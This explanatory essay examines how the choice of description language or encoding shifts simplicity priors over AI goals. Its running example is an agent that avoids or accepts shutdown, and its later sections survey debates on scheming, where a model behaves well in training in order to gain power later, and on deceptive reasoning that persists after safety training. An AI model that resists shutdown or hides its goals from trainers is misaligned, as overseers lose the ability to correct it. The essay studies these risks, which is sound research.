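where x is a cell, meaning a set of exact states that the description doesn't distinguish, and π(x) is the cell's volume in the space of all positions and momenta.

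Ebtekar and Hutter divide states into cells in two ways. For a large body that settles quickly, such as a tank of water, they use measured quantities like temperature and pressure. A hundred of these, to a dozen digits each, take only a few kilobits to record. For other systems, they round every particle's position and momentum. In both cases, they want the next cell to depend, as nearly as possible, only on the present one, as an MDP requires of its states. Whether a division meets this criterion depends on how the world behaves rather than on anyone's vocabulary, but nobody has a general account of which divisions do.

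Under the criterion, the description of a computer can include the status flag again. Two computers at the same temperature and pressure can behave quite differently because their memories differ, so Ebtekar and Hutter treat every memory state separately and describe an m-bit memory by its m bits. A physicist modelling a world that contains an AI system would have the same reason to list the contents of its memory. If one of those bits records whether the agent is running, specifying its position takes 36 bits in an 8-gibibyte memory, but only a few if it comes first.

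The choice of origin for the coordinates can have the same effect. Hutter notes that a young child who believes it is the centre of the world has no trouble locating itself, because it is always at (0,0,0). A robot's sensors also measure distances from the robot. In coordinates centred on the agent, its own hardware takes almost no information to locate, unlike everything else. These coordinates are as physical as those centred on the Earth, so describing the world in physical quantities does not by itself make shutdown a complicated goal.

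Ebtekar and Hutter also measure the length of a state's description given a program for the dynamics, whose own length isn't counted. Under that convention, a reward could define "off" as a state in which no action affects what follows. This definition needs no address, because the transition function already specifies where the agent's actions take effect. If the definition must also include the physics, it takes about 16,000 bits even by Hutter's lower guess.

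Describing the world in physical quantities still leaves the freedom of formatting that Müller illustrated with a box of gas. Ebtekar and Hutter fix one encoding and remark that any standard numerical format would do, which is true for their purposes. They imagine two languages so different that each needs an interpreter of 12 gibibytes (about 10^11 bits) for the other. In physical units, the two would still agree on any system's entropy to within 10^−12 joules per kelvin, which is negligible for anything of everyday size. But entropy is a logarithm, while the odds between two goals are a ratio of weights, so switching between these languages could change the odds by a factor of up to 2^(2 × 10^11).

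They also suggest that a realistic computer has a microscopic control unit with no room to store arbitrary data, and they hope to turn this into a rigorous restriction on reference machines. The restriction would exclude Müller's machine for a million coin flips, but probably not a machine with a short code for an off switch, because that code takes up very little room.

Physicists have made more progress with the splitting of states. According to *The Boltzmann Entropy and Randomness Tests* (2026), algorithmic entropy depends less on the choice of cells than Ludwig Boltzmann's definition does, because the values for different divisions all approximate one underlying quantity. Algorithmic entropy is the sum of the number of bits needed to name a cell and the logarithm of the cell's volume. If one splits a cell into 2^k equal parts, a typical part takes about k more bits to name, but the logarithm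 of its volume falls by k, so the sum hardly changes. A simplicity prior over rewards has no volume term, so nothing in it cancels the effect of splitting the candy into variants.

### Goodman's problem

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the general form of this difficulty with the word "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if it is green and examined before a certain future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses disagree about emeralds first examined after t.

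Whether green or grue is simpler depends on a language's basic words. If they are "green" and "blue", the definition of grue has to mention a date. Specifying a day in the next century takes about 15 bits, which reduces grue's weight by a factor of over 30,000. If the basic words are instead "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps blue and green in the definition of grue, then "green" means grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so its definition needs the date. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists this among the problems that Solomonoff's theory of prediction has to address, because the new words make the odd hypothesis the simpler one.

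The same method works on goals. Suppose a state has two bits, one for whether a robot is on and one for whether a door is open. The robot can move the door while it is on, but shutdown is permanent and the door then stays where it is. Four goals test a single bit. Under average reward, "on" favours avoiding shutdown, "off" favours shutdown, and "open" and "closed" leave the robot indifferent. Now replace the first bit with "matched", which is true if the robot is on and the door is open, or if the robot is off and the door is closed. The robot can make this bit true or false whether it ends up on or off, because it can set the door first. All four one-bit goals now leave it indifferent, and "off" now takes both bits to express. "On" is true exactly when "matched" and "open" agree, and "matched" is true exactly when "on" and "open" agree, so neither bit is more basic as far as the formulas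 go.

The usual reply is that some predicates are more natural than others. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed that inductive reasoning should use only purely qualitative predicates, whose definitions mention no particular times or places. But whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words the language starts with, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Goodman himself appealed to entrenchment, giving "green" priority over "grue" because people have used it in many more predictions, both successful and unsuccessful. Also, if earlier generations had used grue-like words with dates that have since passed, their predictions would have failed.

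That addition is persuasive for emeralds but harder to apply to goals. After t, observing a single emerald can distinguish the green hypothesis from the grue one. There is no such test for goals that differ only about shutdown while the switch is out of reach, as it was for the robot whose off switch was behind a wall.

Whether the shutdown predicate "off" counts as natural also depends on which of the two main standards of naturalness is used. If natural predicates are those that people have long relied on, "off" is an excellent candidate, since engineers use it every day. If they are those that appear in fundamental physics, "off" is a complicated property of a large arrangement of matter. Preferring natural predicates therefore excludes "matched" but does not settle whether "the agent is off" should be a short goal or a long one.

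### Carrying a goal from one description to another

An agent that improves its model of the world has to restate its goal in the new model's terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not mention them at all. The same problem can arise with Ofer's atom list, which is only one of several physical descriptions. A reward that counts atoms is short in Ofer's description but might need a long definition in terms of quantum fields.

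The proposed solution applies to models with finitely many states, where the agent's actions and sensor readings stay the same and only the hidden states change. Let U be the goal in the old model. The method uses a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and scores the new state by the expected value of U under that distribution. A second map goes from old states to new ones. The method chooses the two maps together so that replacing either model with the other, using the maps to translate between them, changes the predicted effects of actions and the predicted sensor readings as little as possible. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. One requirement is that the result not depend on the names of the states.

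In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at either end. Then it discovers the corridor has five positions. The best of ten runs of a simple search matched each end with the corresponding end, and matched the new middle position with each of the two old middle positions with roughly equal probability. The translated goal gives 1 for the right-hand end and 0 for the other four positions, as intended. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change.

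The method removes one kind of arbitrariness because it doesn't depend on names. It might also handle shutdown fairly well, because a state in which actions have no effect and sensors report nothing has a distinctive profile. But it translates a goal that someone has already chosen, and it doesn't determine how probable that goal was. Suppose the original model uses language B, where "off" has 32/63 of the weight. If every goal keeps its weight in the atom-level model, shutdown keeps its majority, even though its program there is long. If the analyst instead computes a new simplicity prior from the atom-level programs, shutdown may lose nearly all its weight. The translation works equally well either way, so the analyst still has to decide which description sets the weights.

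### Variables that two models must share

Perhaps some variables appear in every good model of the world, and the basic words of a fair language should name those. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result of roughly this kind. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains those predictions with latent variables, quantities in the model that the agent does not observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever latent variable he uses.

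A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that once an agent knows the latent variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Redundancy means that either X₁ or X₂ alone determines the latent variable. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant chunks are approximately independent.

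These conditions suffice because Bob's variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, so it must contain all the information they share. Alice's variable can be determined from either part alone, so it is included in that shared information, and Bob's variable must determine it. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, so Alice's variable must be a function of each. If both agents use natural latents, each agent's variable determines the other's.

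Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires some quantity that can be computed from either part, such that the parts are independent once that quantity is known. Many rewards use variables that aren't natural latents. The exact position of a single atom isn't one, because it can't be determined from anything else in the world. The exact number of atoms in two separate boxes isn't one either, because the total can't be computed from either box alone. Yet a sum over atoms is among the shortest rewards in Ofer's model, so a variable can be short in a physical description without being a natural latent.

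"The agent is off" does better because the machine's fan and its power meter each show whether it is running, which makes the variable redundant. It may not mediate, because a heavy workload raises both the fan speed and the power reading while the machine is on. But the first half of the proof requires only that Alice's variable be redundant, so if Bob's variable mediates between the fan and the meter, Bob's variable must determine whether the machine is on. Wentworth and Lorell also expect natural latents where part of a system's state persists while the rest is thoroughly mixed, and permanent shutdown is a good candidate for the persistent part.

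Their theorems allow for approximation, which real cases need, but an approximate guarantee can be uninformative about rare events. In their numerical example, a coin has an unknown bias, and learning that bias leaves about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result of 1,000 flips. That is a good guarantee when the majority is equally likely to be heads or tails. But if an agent is off only one time in a thousand, the total uncertainty about whether it is off is 0.011 bits, so a guarantee of 0.12 bits would hold even if Bob's model contained no information about shutdown.

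The larger gap is that a counterpart need not be short. Wentworth and Lorell show that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, but they don't limit the length of a program for that function. If both agents have a natural latent with just two values, the translation at most swaps them, which takes a very short program. If Bob's latent is a much richer description of the machine, perhaps one that lists its atoms, then "off" is some function of that description, and a goal that Alice can specify in one bit could take Bob thousands.

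## Rewards built from an agent's learned features

The same goal can be short in one encoding and long in another. One way to keep the analyst from having to choose an encoding is to measure each agent's goals using the features that agent has learned. Features are the intermediate quantities that a trained neural network computes from its raw input, such as whether an image contains a face or whether a sentence is a question. On this proposal, a goal is simple for an agent if it takes few bits to state using features that its network already computes.

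The usual way to build a reward from features is a weighted sum,

R(s) = α₁f₁(s) + α₂f₂(s) + … + αₖfₖ(s),

where fᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in state s and the weight αᵢ sets how much that feature counts. The simplest rewards of this kind use a single feature with a positive weight. If a network has a million features, naming one takes about 20 bits. "The agent is off" is then a 20-bit goal if one feature tracks it, and a 60-bit goal if it takes a combination of three.

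### The candy example with features

Suppose the agent in the candy example has the features "sweet" and "warm". Candy and chocolate are sweet, and the hug is warm. A reward for sweetness leaves candy and chocolate tied, and a reward for warmth favours waiting. No weighted sum of the two features can make candy strictly best, because candy and chocolate have the same features. Another agent might have the features "immediate", which is true only of candy, and "chocolate-flavoured", which is true only of chocolate. Candy is then best under one of the two single-feature rewards, the reward for immediacy.

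The table adds two more pairs. In the middle columns, the two single-feature rewards are equally likely. In the last column, the two weights are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero.

| Features | Candy strictly best | Waiting strictly best | Tie | Candy strictly best, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet, warm | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Immediate, chocolate-flavoured | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/8 |
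| Sweet, chocolate-flavoured | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Sweet, immediate | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

All four agents face the same choice between the same three outcomes. With random weights on the features, waiting is strictly best at least half the time for every pair. If the reward is a single feature, the result depends on the pair, ranging from waiting never being worse than the alternative to it never being strictly best.

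Turner lists as a limit of the orbit theorems that practical reward functions usually depend on features, and a relabelled reward function may not be expressible in those features. The first pair shows this. Exchanging candy and the hug turns a reward for warmth into a reward for candy alone, which no weights on "sweet" and "warm" can produce. The reward function that can't be expressed here favours candy, but in other cases it can favour waiting. If an agent's only feature is "immediate" and its weight must be positive, candy is always best, and the relabelled rewards for chocolate and for the hug can't be expressed.

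### Swapping features instead of states

Turner and Tadepalli build this restriction into their theorem. Their n-to-1 result holds within a limited set of allowed parameters, but only if each relabelling used in the proof turns every allowed parameter that favours the smaller set of outcomes into another allowed one. Turner separately worked out that, for features, it is enough if describing a state by its features and then swapping the features always gives the same result as swapping the states and then describing the resulting state.

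In Turner's example, an agent can go left, where it can reach a triangle, or right, where it can reach a circle or a star. If every state can have its own reward, the theorems guarantee that at least half of each orbit favours going right. If the reward depends only on the shape under the agent, the guarantee rises to two-thirds of the ways of rearranging the three shapes' weights. Features can therefore strengthen the tendency to keep options open.

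Learned features can also remove the symmetry between options. Suppose the features are the agent's coordinates, going left leads to (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1). The two sides look alike on a map, but swapping the coordinates cannot turn one into the other. If the reward gives both coordinates a weight of −1, going left is best, and swapping the weights changes nothing. The features "sweet" and "immediate" behave similarly. Candy has both, so if both weights are positive, it beats everything else, whichever weight is larger.

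Turner's most relevant case has two features, one for being dead and one for being alive. Swapping their weights turns a goal that favours survival into one that favours death, so the odds between the two kinds of goal are 1 to 1, although unrestricted rewards in the same environment might favour survival by 1,000 to 1 or more. The odds would also be 1 to 1 for a network that bases its goals only on a learned flag for whether the agent is alive.

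Turner and Tadepalli also discuss a version of Montezuma's Revenge that rewards the player for the items it holds at the end. A player that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. If the training algorithm can explore three more rooms, it can also find a sword, and the player can then finish with the sword alone or with both items. They assume that the reward gives the two items positive, unequal weights. They argue that if training produces a player that stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the weights would make training produce a player that leaves. An optimal player would leave even without the swap, because both items together are always worth more than the key.

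The assumption of positive weights matters more than the exchange. If every weight is negative, finishing with nothing is best, so the player has no reason to leave, and rearranging the weights doesn't change this. Turner made the same point about the strategy game StarCraft II, where an agent trained with a positive weight on any resource learns to gather it, and one trained with all-negative weights learns to throw its resources away. A commenter replied that an agent with a large initial stock might first cripple its opponent so that it could throw the stock away without interference. Turner agreed that such games could have different incentives. Negative weights are as probable as positive ones if the language uses one bit to encode the sign, but less probable if weights are positive by default.

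The training algorithm matters as well. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never learns to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no change of weights can redirect it to another room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be easier to redirect and will therefore tend more strongly to seek power.

### Goals as pointers into a trained model

Some arguments about scheming measure the simplicity of goals in roughly this way. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* defines a schemer as an AI system that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes three kinds of model that would perform perfectly in training. The first has the intended goal built in. The second has a pointer to the part of its world model that represents what its trainers want. The third has some unrelated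 long-term goal, and performs well because it understands that it is being trained.

A pointer can be much shorter than the thing it points to. Hubinger compares this to a duckling, which takes the first thing it sees to be its mother and so doesn't need to be born with a detailed picture of one. This rule fails if the duckling sees a human first, so the pointer may need more detail. A model meant to do what its trainers want might point to whatever a particular person says, whoever sits in a particular chair or whatever a particular computer stores, and these differ in unusual cases.

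As Carlsmith reports it, Hubinger's simplicity argument divides a model's complexity into that of its world model, its procedure for pursuing goals, and the goal itself. Only the goal differs between the three kinds of model. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to scheme, so training that favours simple goals can arrive at the simplest of these, while an aligned model needs one particular goal.

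Carlsmith doubts that a schemer's simpler goal would save many parameters. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, or one millionth of the network. A schemer would save less than that, because it needs the concept of honesty to pass for honest. It would save only the difference in length between a pointer to its own goal and a pointer to honesty. Even if the network had 2^50 concepts, an efficient pointer would take about 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is one 20-billionth of the network.

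Scheming also takes extra reasoning. Carlsmith imagines a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and supposes that deciding to play along with training takes at least ten of them, or 0.1%. The simpler goal saves 0.0001% of the parameters, even on the generous figure of a million parameters. Carlsmith concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs this saving, but adds that both effects could be too small to matter.

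Fifty bits are a negligible share of a network, but under a simplicity prior they change the odds by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. The share is the right measure if training favours short goals only because they free parameters for other uses, while the odds are right if the probability of training selecting a goal halves with each extra bit. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume the latter. The disagreement about how much simplicity favours schemers is therefore largely about how strongly training responds to a given number of bits.

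The length of a pointer also depends on how the network stores its concepts. In Carlsmith's illustration, they are in a numbered list, with pleasure at 15 and wabi-sabi, a Japanese aesthetic ideal, at 125,355. The whole-number code used earlier for environments with many states needs 7 bits for the first number and 33 for the second, which makes pleasure 67 million times as probable a goal. Swapping the two positions would reverse this without changing what the network has learned. Carlsmith regards the list as a toy example and sees no clear reason why a complex concept should be harder to point to than a simple one.

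Carlsmith notes that if training selected strongly for short pointers, a system trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, simply because hydrogen had the shortest pointer. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. Concepts that come up often in training may become easier to point to, but this would also shorten the pointers to the goals that the trainers intended.

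### The dispute over counting arguments

According to a simple counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer, because schemers can have many different goals and aligned models only a few. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which the many ways to end up with a schemer are reason to take the possibility seriously unless there is some reason to think training avoids it.

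Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks cannot generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 sums of four-digit numbers. There are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every possible problem, and nearly all of those that fit the 992 sums get most other problems wrong, yet the network learned to add. Wider networks, which can represent more functions, usually generalise better than narrow ones.

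Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability if nothing favours one over another. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, if the only two are that an event happens and that it doesn't, any event has a probability of one half. They also object to appeals to simplicity. If "simple" means having a short description in an efficient language, one that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then calling schemers simple just repeats the claim that they are likely.

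Hubinger replied that the argument about addition should instead count the programs or parameter settings that produce each function, because a short rule leaves many bits free and can therefore be written in many ways. A program that stores the 992 answers without finding a pattern needs about 14,173 bits for them, and it can do anything on other problems. A program that adds needs far fewer bits in any ordinary language, so a simplicity prior favours addition by an enormous factor, which a compiler constant of a few hundred bits could not reverse.

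One of the essay's two authors answered that results about Turing machines need not apply to neural networks. This author held that the right measure is the distribution from which engineers draw a network's initial parameters, and that an argument using it would no longer appeal to indifference. Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work and said that the argument for scheming had always been about parameters. Critics pointed out that Hubinger had spoken in the talk of only one model of the first kind, although many parameter settings give a network the same behaviour.

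The reply defends counting against the comparison with addition, but training data provide less evidence about a schemer's goal than about a rule for addition. Wrong rules for addition fail on the training problems, so the 992 answers provide thousands of bits of evidence against them. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that a capable schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goal is, so the data can't reveal which goal it has. The commenter also noted that "pick a goal at random" is itself a short specification. Suppose the intended goal takes g bits to specify, scheming takes s bits of extra machinery, and the schemer's goal is left to chance. The odds of a schemer against an aligned model are then 2^(g − s) to 1. If g is 50, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of scheming when s is 40, and 1,024 to 1 against it when s is 60. Both g and s depend on the network's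 encoding, and nobody has measured either.

Belrose and Pope reject this calculation's assumption that a network has a separate part for its goal. They think networks learn many habits that depend on context, and that a goal is a summary of the resulting behaviour. Another commenter cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to go right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin had always been at the right-hand edge. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. Training data can evidently determine which of two goals an agent learns when the goals lead to different behaviour in training. The experiment is less informative about an agent that understands its training and hides its goal.

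*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate why the choice of description matters. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint along a random radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint anywhere in the disc. One commenter objected that goals friendly to humans would have a tiny share under almost any description of the possible goals. The author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, and that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, but evolution has produced legs repeatedly.

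The commenter's claim is more plausible for friendliness, a narrow target, than for avoiding shutdown. Languages A and B are both short and orderly, but one gives more weight to shutdown and the other to avoiding it.

### Which functions networks favour

Measurements could replace some of these counts. One kind of experiment sets a network's parameters at random many times and records how often each function appears. Carlsmith cites work by Mingard, including an experiment on a network with several binary inputs and one binary output. Functions with low Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure of how well a string compresses by reusing its earlier patterns, appeared more often.

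To compress a function, one writes its outputs as a string, so the compressed length can also depend on the order in which the inputs are listed. With three binary inputs listed from 000 to 111, "the first input is 1" becomes 00001111 and "the last input is 1" becomes 01010101. A fully connected network with independent random weights treats its inputs alike, so it produces both functions equally often, although they may compress to different lengths.

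Carlsmith is less impressed by the Levin bound, a theoretical result that the probability of a function falls exponentially as its description length grows. For any distribution over functions, one can construct a code that gives the probable functions short descriptions, so the bound may reveal little about networks in particular. Measurements with Lempel–Ziv complexity are more informative because that measure does not depend on the network.

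Ordinary training adds further selection by avoiding functions that a network can represent but that generalise badly. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on new data. These networks reached nearly perfect accuracy in training but less than 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training of the same kind of network reached 98.5% on the test, although many of the bad solutions lay close by.

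Carlsmith gives a reason not to extend this to goals. A preference for simple functions may help a network because patterns in the world tend to be simple. But no fact about the world makes a simple goal more correct than a complicated one, so that explanation gives no reason to expect training to favour simple goals.

With a single artificial neuron, we can calculate exactly how input format and architecture affect the result. The robot in this example can be on or off and can open or close a door before switching off. The neuron multiplies the on/off bit and the door bit by random weights, adds the results, and gives a reward of 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. A second version also adds a random offset to the sum. The weights and offset come independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The table gives the probability that each choice is strictly optimal under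 average reward. The door bit is 1 for open and 0 for closed, except in the last row, where it is 1 or −1.

| Code for on and off | Avoidance, no offset | Shutdown, no offset | Avoidance, with offset | Shutdown, with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.098 | 0.125 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.098 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.196 | 0.196 |

In the remaining cases the robot is indifferent. Without an offset, a state coded 0 adds nothing to the sum, so when "off" is coded 0, any reward must come from the open door. Either coding "off" as 1 or adding an offset reverses the odds. Coding the two values symmetrically makes the odds even. Larger networks may be less sensitive to the coding, and training could overwrite the initial preference. Because a network uses the same weights for every state, this could happen even for states that never came up in training,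 but the training data would not test the result there.

The earlier maze experiment with extra dish channels supports the same conclusion, since the input format influenced the goal even though the task stayed the same.

### Whether different networks share features

If networks with different architectures learned the same features, the agent's own encoding would also be less arbitrary across agents. How much this would help depends on whether the networks share the individual features or only the weighted sums that those features can express. In the candy example, "sweet" is the sum of "immediate" and "chocolate-flavoured", so the last three pairs in the first table can express exactly the same weighted sums. Yet candy is strictly best for half of the single-feature rewards in two of those pairs and for none in the other.

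Common measures of similarity between networks can miss such differences. Centred kernel alignment, for example, gives the same score after a rotation of a network's features, which replaces them with certain combinations of one another. Rotating "immediate" and "chocolate-flavoured" by 45 degrees gives, up to scale, "sweet" and a feature that is 1 for candy, −1 for chocolate and 0 for the hug. This rotation reduces the share of single-feature rewards for which waiting is strictly best from half to none.

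With random normal weights, the probability that candy is strictly best is 3/8 both before and after the rotation. Using a prior that treats all directions in the feature space alike requires only that networks share that space, whereas a simplicity prior that favours rewards with few features requires that they share the individual features. The simplicity prior also requires evidence that networks learn goals based on individual features, since a network could just as well learn to pursue a combination of them.

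Even if all networks learned the same features, that would not show whether simple goals favour power-seeking. The shared encoding would resemble language B if every network had a feature for "off" and none for "running", and language C if the reverse were true.

### A training process as a reference machine

An architecture, a set of training data and a training algorithm together give each possible goal some probability. Call the whole process T, and let P_T(g) be the probability that it produces a network with goal g. One can then define a length for each goal,

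L_T(g) = −log₂ P_T(g),

so that a goal with probability 1/8 has a length of 3 bits. In this sense every training process acts as a reference machine. But these lengths are simple only in what Carlsmith calls the trivial sense, since they restate the probabilities. They would explain something if a length measured independently, such as the number of features a goal uses, predicted how often training produces it.

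Two training processes also need not agree, even up to a constant, on the length of a goal. The invariance theorem holds because one machine can run the other's programs through a fixed interpreter, and nothing comparable connects two training processes. The single neuron shows how they can disagree. With the code 1 and 0 and no offset, the goal "on with the door closed, and nothing else" has probability 1/8, or 3 bits. If the code changes to 1 and −1, the neuron always rewards exactly two of the four states, so this goal has probability zero and infinite length.

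One could still measure how far two processes differ on the goals that both produce, but only with many training runs. Seeing a goal of length L bits even once takes about 2^L runs, so Brown and Young's 108 maze agents are enough to detect goals of up to about 7 bits. Measuring the 50-bit differences in Carlsmith's example would take about 10^15 runs.

The share of agents that avoid shutdown is much easier to measure, because it doesn't require knowing the length of any particular goal. With 108 agents, the margin of error is at most about nine percentage points. Distinguishing 0.098 from 0.125, the smallest difference in the single-neuron table, would take about 1,200 agents. An experimenter could train such a group for each combination of architecture, input format and training data, then give every agent access to an off switch that it couldn't reach during training. The task would have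 to stay the same so that any difference came from the encoding or the network.

Such experiments are feasible only for small networks, since developers train each of the largest models only once or a few times. The results may not hold for large models. Hubinger reports that when researchers deliberately trained language models to reason deceptively, later safety training tended to remove the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. A critic replied that deliberately implanted reasoning may respond to training differently from reasoning that a model develops in pursuit of its own goal.
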